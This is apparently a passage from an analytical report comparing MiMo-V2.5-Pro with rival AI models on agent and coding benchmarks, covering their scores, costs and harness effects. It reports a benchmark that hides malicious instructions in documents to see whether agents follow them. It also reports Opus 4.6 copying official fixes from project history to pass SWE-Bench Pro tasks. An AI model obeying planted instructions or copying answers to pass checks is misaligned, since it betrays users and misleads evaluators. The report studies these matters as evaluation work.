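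Being limited to text hurt MiMo-V2.5-Pro on Vibe Code Bench, the web-app test, where it scored 34.1% and the smaller MiMo-V2.5 scored 42.2%. The smaller model could look at screenshots of its app to find bugs, but the Pro model could not. Vals AI considers this the main reason the Pro model ranked lower in June. On the October version of the index, though, that eight-point gap would make a difference of only about one point.

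Vals AI also noticed that both models sometimes reasoned in Chinese, and occasionally answered in it, whatever the language of the prompt. On a test called SAGE, which asks a model to grade a student's answer, the models in some cases ignored the instructions and solved the student's problem instead. That would be annoying in a real product, even if the solution was right.

The model did well on older academic tests, scoring 84.6% on MMLU-Pro and 82.6% on GPQA Diamond. Its MMLU-Pro score is 16 points above the base model's score on Xiaomi's model card.

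### Two benchmarks of shorter agent tasks

*WildClawBench* (Ding, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 60 tasks in English and Chinese. In one task, the agent must turn a 45-minute football match into a report with clips of the goals. Other tasks hide malicious instructions in a document to see whether the agent follows them. The agent gets a real command line, browser and file system, whereas Claw-Eval relies heavily on simulated services.

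The main results use the OpenClaw harness for every model. Grading uses fixed rules where possible, including for the agent's side effects, and GPT-5.4 judges the rest. GPT-5.4 therefore judges some of its own work, which could give it a small advantage.

*OmniStepBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests something similar but isn't independent of Xiaomi, since seven of its ten authors list a Xiaomi affiliation. It adapts 233 tasks from 22 existing benchmarks and again uses OpenClaw for every model. MiMo-V2.5-Pro attempted only the 162 text tasks.

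| Model | WildClawBench, all tasks | WildClawBench, text tasks | OmniStepBench, text tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.6 | 54.6 | 75.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.3 | 58.0 | 75.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43.7 | 51.4 | 73.2 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 43.0 | 48.1 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.8 | 38.7 | 74.3 |

On WildClawBench, MiMo-V2.5-Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 8.6 points and GPT-5.4 by 7.3. MiMo accepts only text input, but that doesn't explain these gaps. Without the 26 tasks that involve images, audio or video, the gap to Opus shrinks by two points, but the gap to GPT-5.4 grows to almost ten points. On those multimodal tasks, MiMo beat DeepSeek V4 Pro 36.2 to 33.6, presumably by using tools to extract text and other data from the files.

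With 34 text tasks, a score near 50% could have a standard error of up to 8.6 points, so the order of neighbouring models is uncertain. Ding and colleagues also dropped any task on which all the models in a pilot scored less than 0.2 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. This makes sense for a benchmark meant to separate models, but it probably makes the gaps larger than they would be on a random selection of similar work.

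Each task has a time limit of 5 to 20 minutes, and the average limit is almost 15. MiMo-V2.5-Pro took 7.5 minutes on average, less than Opus 4.6, so the time limits probably didn't put it at a special disadvantage.

OmniStepBench hardly separates good models. The five April models are within 2.8 points of each other, less than one standard error. MiMo-V2.5-Pro did best of the five on the text tasks that need several steps and tools, with 61.2 against 59.6 for GPT-5.4 and 58.3 for Opus 4.6, but there are only 55 such tasks. The highest text score is only 81.2, from GPT-6.1 Sol, a much newer OpenAI model. The tie is therefore weak evidence that the April models were equally good, even before considering who wrote the benchmark.

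Its token counts are more useful, because they bear on Xiaomi's claim that MiMo-V2.5-Pro needs 40–60% fewer tokens than the closed models. Liu and colleagues found that the model used 230,000 tokens per text task, which is 15% fewer than Opus 4.6 and 5% fewer than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but 25% more than GPT-5.4. The large saving on Claw-Eval evidently doesn't extend to every kind of agent work. Xiaomi's low prices still made MiMo-V2.5-Pro very cheap, at about 1 cent per task compared with 12 cents for GPT-5.4 and 42 cents for Opus.

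### DeepSWE

The startup Datacurve released DeepSWE in late May 2026. Like SWE-Bench Pro, it tests agents on changes to open-source projects, but Datacurve wrote its 113 tasks from scratch instead of taking them from the projects' histories. In one task, the agent has to add functions to an existing library for comparing and merging XML files. All the April models came out before the benchmark, so none could have trained on its solutions.

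The tasks are also much bigger. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, the reference solutions add 668 lines on average, compared with 120 for SWE-Bench Pro. The instructions are less than half as long as SWE-Bench Pro's, so the agent has to work out more on its own.

Every model runs in the same simple harness, mini-SWE-agent, without internet access. According to Epoch AI, which republishes the results, each configuration attempts the full set four times, and the score is the share of attempts that pass. Running out of time or context counts as a failure, but a fault at the company serving the model doesn't.

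*DeepSWE Measuring frontier coding agents*, a copy of the launch leaderboard, has most of the scores below. Datacurve's later leaderboard adds Opus 4.6 and the average cost per attempt. Dividing that cost by the score gives the cost per passing solution. The SWE-Bench Pro column shows the developers' reported scores, except for Opus 4.6, which has the higher of its two published scores.

| Model | SWE-Bench Pro | DeepSWE | Cost per attempt | Cost per passing solution |
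|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, xhigh effort | 57.7% | 56% | $4.38 | $8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, max effort | 57.3% | 28% | $5.39 | $19 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 58.6% | 24% | $3.16 | $13 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 57.2% | 19% | $1.99 | $10 |
| GLM-5.1 | 58.4% | 18% | $7.46 | $41 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.2% | 10% | $1.84 | $18 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.4% | 8% | $4.22 | $53 |

Seven models that were within five points of each other on SWE-Bench Pro are spread across 48 points here. GPT-5.4's lead over MiMo-V2.5-Pro is far too large to be luck. Opus 4.6 leads it by nine points, or about ten tasks. Each score has a standard error of around four points, so Opus was probably better, but not certainly. The same goes for MiMo-V2.5-Pro's similar leads over Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

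GPT-5.4 also cost less per passing solution than MiMo-V2.5-Pro, because MiMo-V2.5-Pro failed so often. If Datacurve's figures use Xiaomi's launch prices, the later price cuts would bring MiMo-V2.5-Pro's cost below $5 and make it the cheaper of the two. But that doesn't include the time someone spends identifying MiMo-V2.5-Pro's failed attempts, which are four out of five.

Datacurve attributes the closeness of SWE-Bench Pro scores to grading errors. It used a model to review attempts at 30 tasks each from SWE-Bench Pro and DeepSWE. The model disagreed with about a third of the official verdicts on SWE-Bench Pro, mostly because correct solutions had been marked as failures, and with fewer than 2% on DeepSWE. Grading errors should therefore obscure the differences between models much less on DeepSWE.

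The review also found that Opus 4.6 copied the official fix from the project's history in more than 12% of its SWE-Bench Pro attempts, which accounted for about a quarter of its passes. GPT-5.4 never did this. Opus still scored 56.7% when the Center for AI Safety hid the history, so copying doesn't explain why it did so much worse on DeepSWE.

VentureBeat points out that Datacurve has commercial interests and that an AI model made the judgements in Datacurve's review. Datacurve has published the tasks, the full records of the attempts and the harness, so others can check the results. The benchmark has few tasks about finding bugs or reorganising code, and none in Java or C++, so GPT-5.4 may not be three times as good for a team that mainly does such work.

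### Xiaomi's results from October 2026

Xiaomi released MiMo-V2.6-Pro on 21 September 2026, according to *'Better than DeepSeek'* (Franzen, 2026). It has the same parameter count and price as MiMo-V2.5-Pro, but also accepts images, audio and video. *MiMo-V2.6*, the paper on the new model, compares it with its predecessor and several newer closed models.

| Test | What the agent does | MiMo-V2.5-Pro | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Claude Opus 5 |
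|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | makes large changes to software | 19.0 | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| ProgramBench | rebuilds a program from its compiled form | 12.5 | 26.5 | 37.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | works in a terminal | 65.2 | 89.9 | 89.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | works on harder tasks in a terminal | 1.5 | 34.9 | 49.0 |
| AutomationBench | runs workflows across simulated business apps | 16.0 | 53.1 | 50.3 |
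| Toolathlon-Verified | works through long tasks with many tools | 49.1 | 76.9 | 80.6 |
| JobBench | does work that experts want to delegate | 25.0 | 62.0 | 65.7 |
| Agents' Last Exam | does long professional tasks | 13.2 | 31.6 | 31.6 |

Xiaomi probably didn't run all of these tests itself. The DeepSWE scores for MiMo-V2.5-Pro and the closed models are all whole numbers, while those for the two new Xiaomi models aren't. The 70.0 that Xiaomi lists for Claude Fable 5 also matches the public leaderboard of 20 June, which *DeepSWE Benchmark updated with GLM 5.2 and updated results for other models* (2026) reproduces. MiMo-V2.5-Pro isn't on that leaderboard, so Xiaomi may have listed the model's 19% from the first version of the test under version 1.1. Any error is probably small, since GPT-5.5 dropped only from 70% to 67% between versions.

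Xiaomi's table includes none of the April rivals, but other results help show how much of the gap is due to newer competition. Opus 4.6 scored 28% on DeepSWE, so about 46 of the 55 points between MiMo-V2.5-Pro and Opus 5 are the difference between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.

The terminal tests show a similar pattern. On Terminal-Bench 2.0 in April, MiMo-V2.5-Pro scored 68.4% and Opus 4.6 scored 65.4%. On version 2.1, MiMo-V2.5-Pro scored 65.2%, about the same as before, and Opus 5 scored 89.1%. Most of that 24-point gap must come from Anthropic's progress, unless Opus 4.6 would have done far better on the revised tasks than on the originals.

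Vals AI's results also suggest that MiMo-V2.5-Pro kept up with DeepSeek V4 Pro on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The smaller MiMo-V2.5 was the best open-weight model there in June, with 60.7%, so DeepSeek's preview can't have scored higher if Vals AI had tested it by then. For the same reason, MiMo-V2.5-Pro can't have scored more than 60.7% when Vals AI ran it, which is at least 4.5 points less than Xiaomi reports.

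The other tests in the table leave open how MiMo-V2.5-Pro compares with April models. It scored 1.5% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, so a weaker model could hardly do noticeably worse. GPT-5.4 might have scored 15%, or only 3%. MiMo-V2.5-Pro's scores on AutomationBench and Toolathlon-Verified are further above zero, so April models could differ more clearly there.

The paper's cybersecurity results are a reason for some caution about its lowest scores. MiMo-V2.5-Pro scored 0.0 on Xiaomi's private security test, on which its successor scored 80.2, but it scored 40.0 on CyberGym, which tests whether agents can reproduce known vulnerabilities. Xiaomi doesn't explain the zero. A model with some skill at security work might score zero because it refused the tasks or because the setup didn't suit it.

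### Tuning, longer tasks or the harness?

MiMo-V2.5-Pro scored 38 points lower on DeepSWE than on SWE-Bench Pro. Opus 4.6 fell 29 points, Kimi K2.6 35, GLM-5.1 40, Gemini 3.1 Pro 44 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 47. Only GPT-5.4 scored about the same on both. If Xiaomi had tuned its model to SWE-Bench Pro and its rivals hadn't, MiMo-V2.5-Pro should have fallen further than they did, but three of the six fell further than it.

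So there is little sign that Xiaomi tuned its model more than most developers did. Nearly all of them may have done it, and OpenAI may have done it less. The drops aren't enough to tell, because they would look much the same if DeepSWE were just harder and GPT-5.4 were better at hard tasks.

WildClawBench uses tasks its researchers wrote themselves, and MiMo-V2.5-Pro was about 7 points behind GPT-5.4 there, compared with 37 on DeepSWE. Unfamiliar tasks alone therefore don't seem to explain the larger gap. This is only suggestive, because the two benchmarks test quite different work. WildClawBench tasks take minutes and don't require the hundreds of lines of code that DeepSWE tasks do.

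Longer tasks are a better explanation. Suppose a task has *n* steps, the agent has the same chance *p* of getting each step right, and a single mistake ruins the result. The chance of success is

*pⁿ*

An agent that gets 96% of steps right will complete 66% of tasks with ten steps but only 1.7% of tasks with 100 steps. One that gets 99% right will complete 90% of the short tasks and 37% of the long ones. The first agent's completion rates happen to be close to MiMo-V2.5-Pro's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 4.0, and the second agent's are close to MiMo-V2.6-Pro's.

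The example shows how a small difference in reliability can become a huge difference in scores without any tuning. It is simplified, because real agents can notice and correct their mistakes, and version 4.0 surely isn't just version 2.1 with ten times as many steps. But it fits the earlier results from Artificial Analysis, where Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 pulled away from MiMo-V2.5-Pro when the terminal tasks or the index became harder. Gemini's steep drop on DeepSWE fits less well, so a model that is good at long terminal tasks isn't necessarily good at large software changes.

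MiMo-V2.6-Pro is no bigger than MiMo-V2.5-Pro but scores much higher on DeepSWE, so size can't be what limited the older model. *MiMo-V2.6* describes spending $2.6 million on reinforcement learning, in which the new model attempted tasks and learned from the results. This raised its DeepSWE score from 58.4 to 72.6. It was already almost 40 points ahead of MiMo-V2.5-Pro before then, so earlier training, which included many records of agents at work, probably mattered more. However, Xiaomi tracked DeepSWE during the reinforcement learning, and the tasks were public by then, so the new model's score is less reliable than the April models' scores.

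The remaining possible explanation is the harness. On DeepSWE, mini-SWE-agent makes every model edit files through the command line, even if its developer trained it with a special editing tool. VentureBeat mentions such tools for both GPT and Claude models, so this doesn't obviously put MiMo-V2.5-Pro at the greatest disadvantage. MiMo-V2.5-Pro took 28 minutes per attempt, compared with 27 for GPT-5.4, so it is unlikely to have run out of time more often.

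The scores of Xiaomi's models can depend on the harness. In WildClawBench, Ding and colleagues found that the score of MiMo-V2-Pro, the predecessor of MiMo-V2.5-Pro, differed by 18 points between two harnesses, Claude Code and Hermes Agent. An effect of that size could erase Opus 4.6's nine-point lead on DeepSWE, but it would close only about half of the gap to GPT-5.4.
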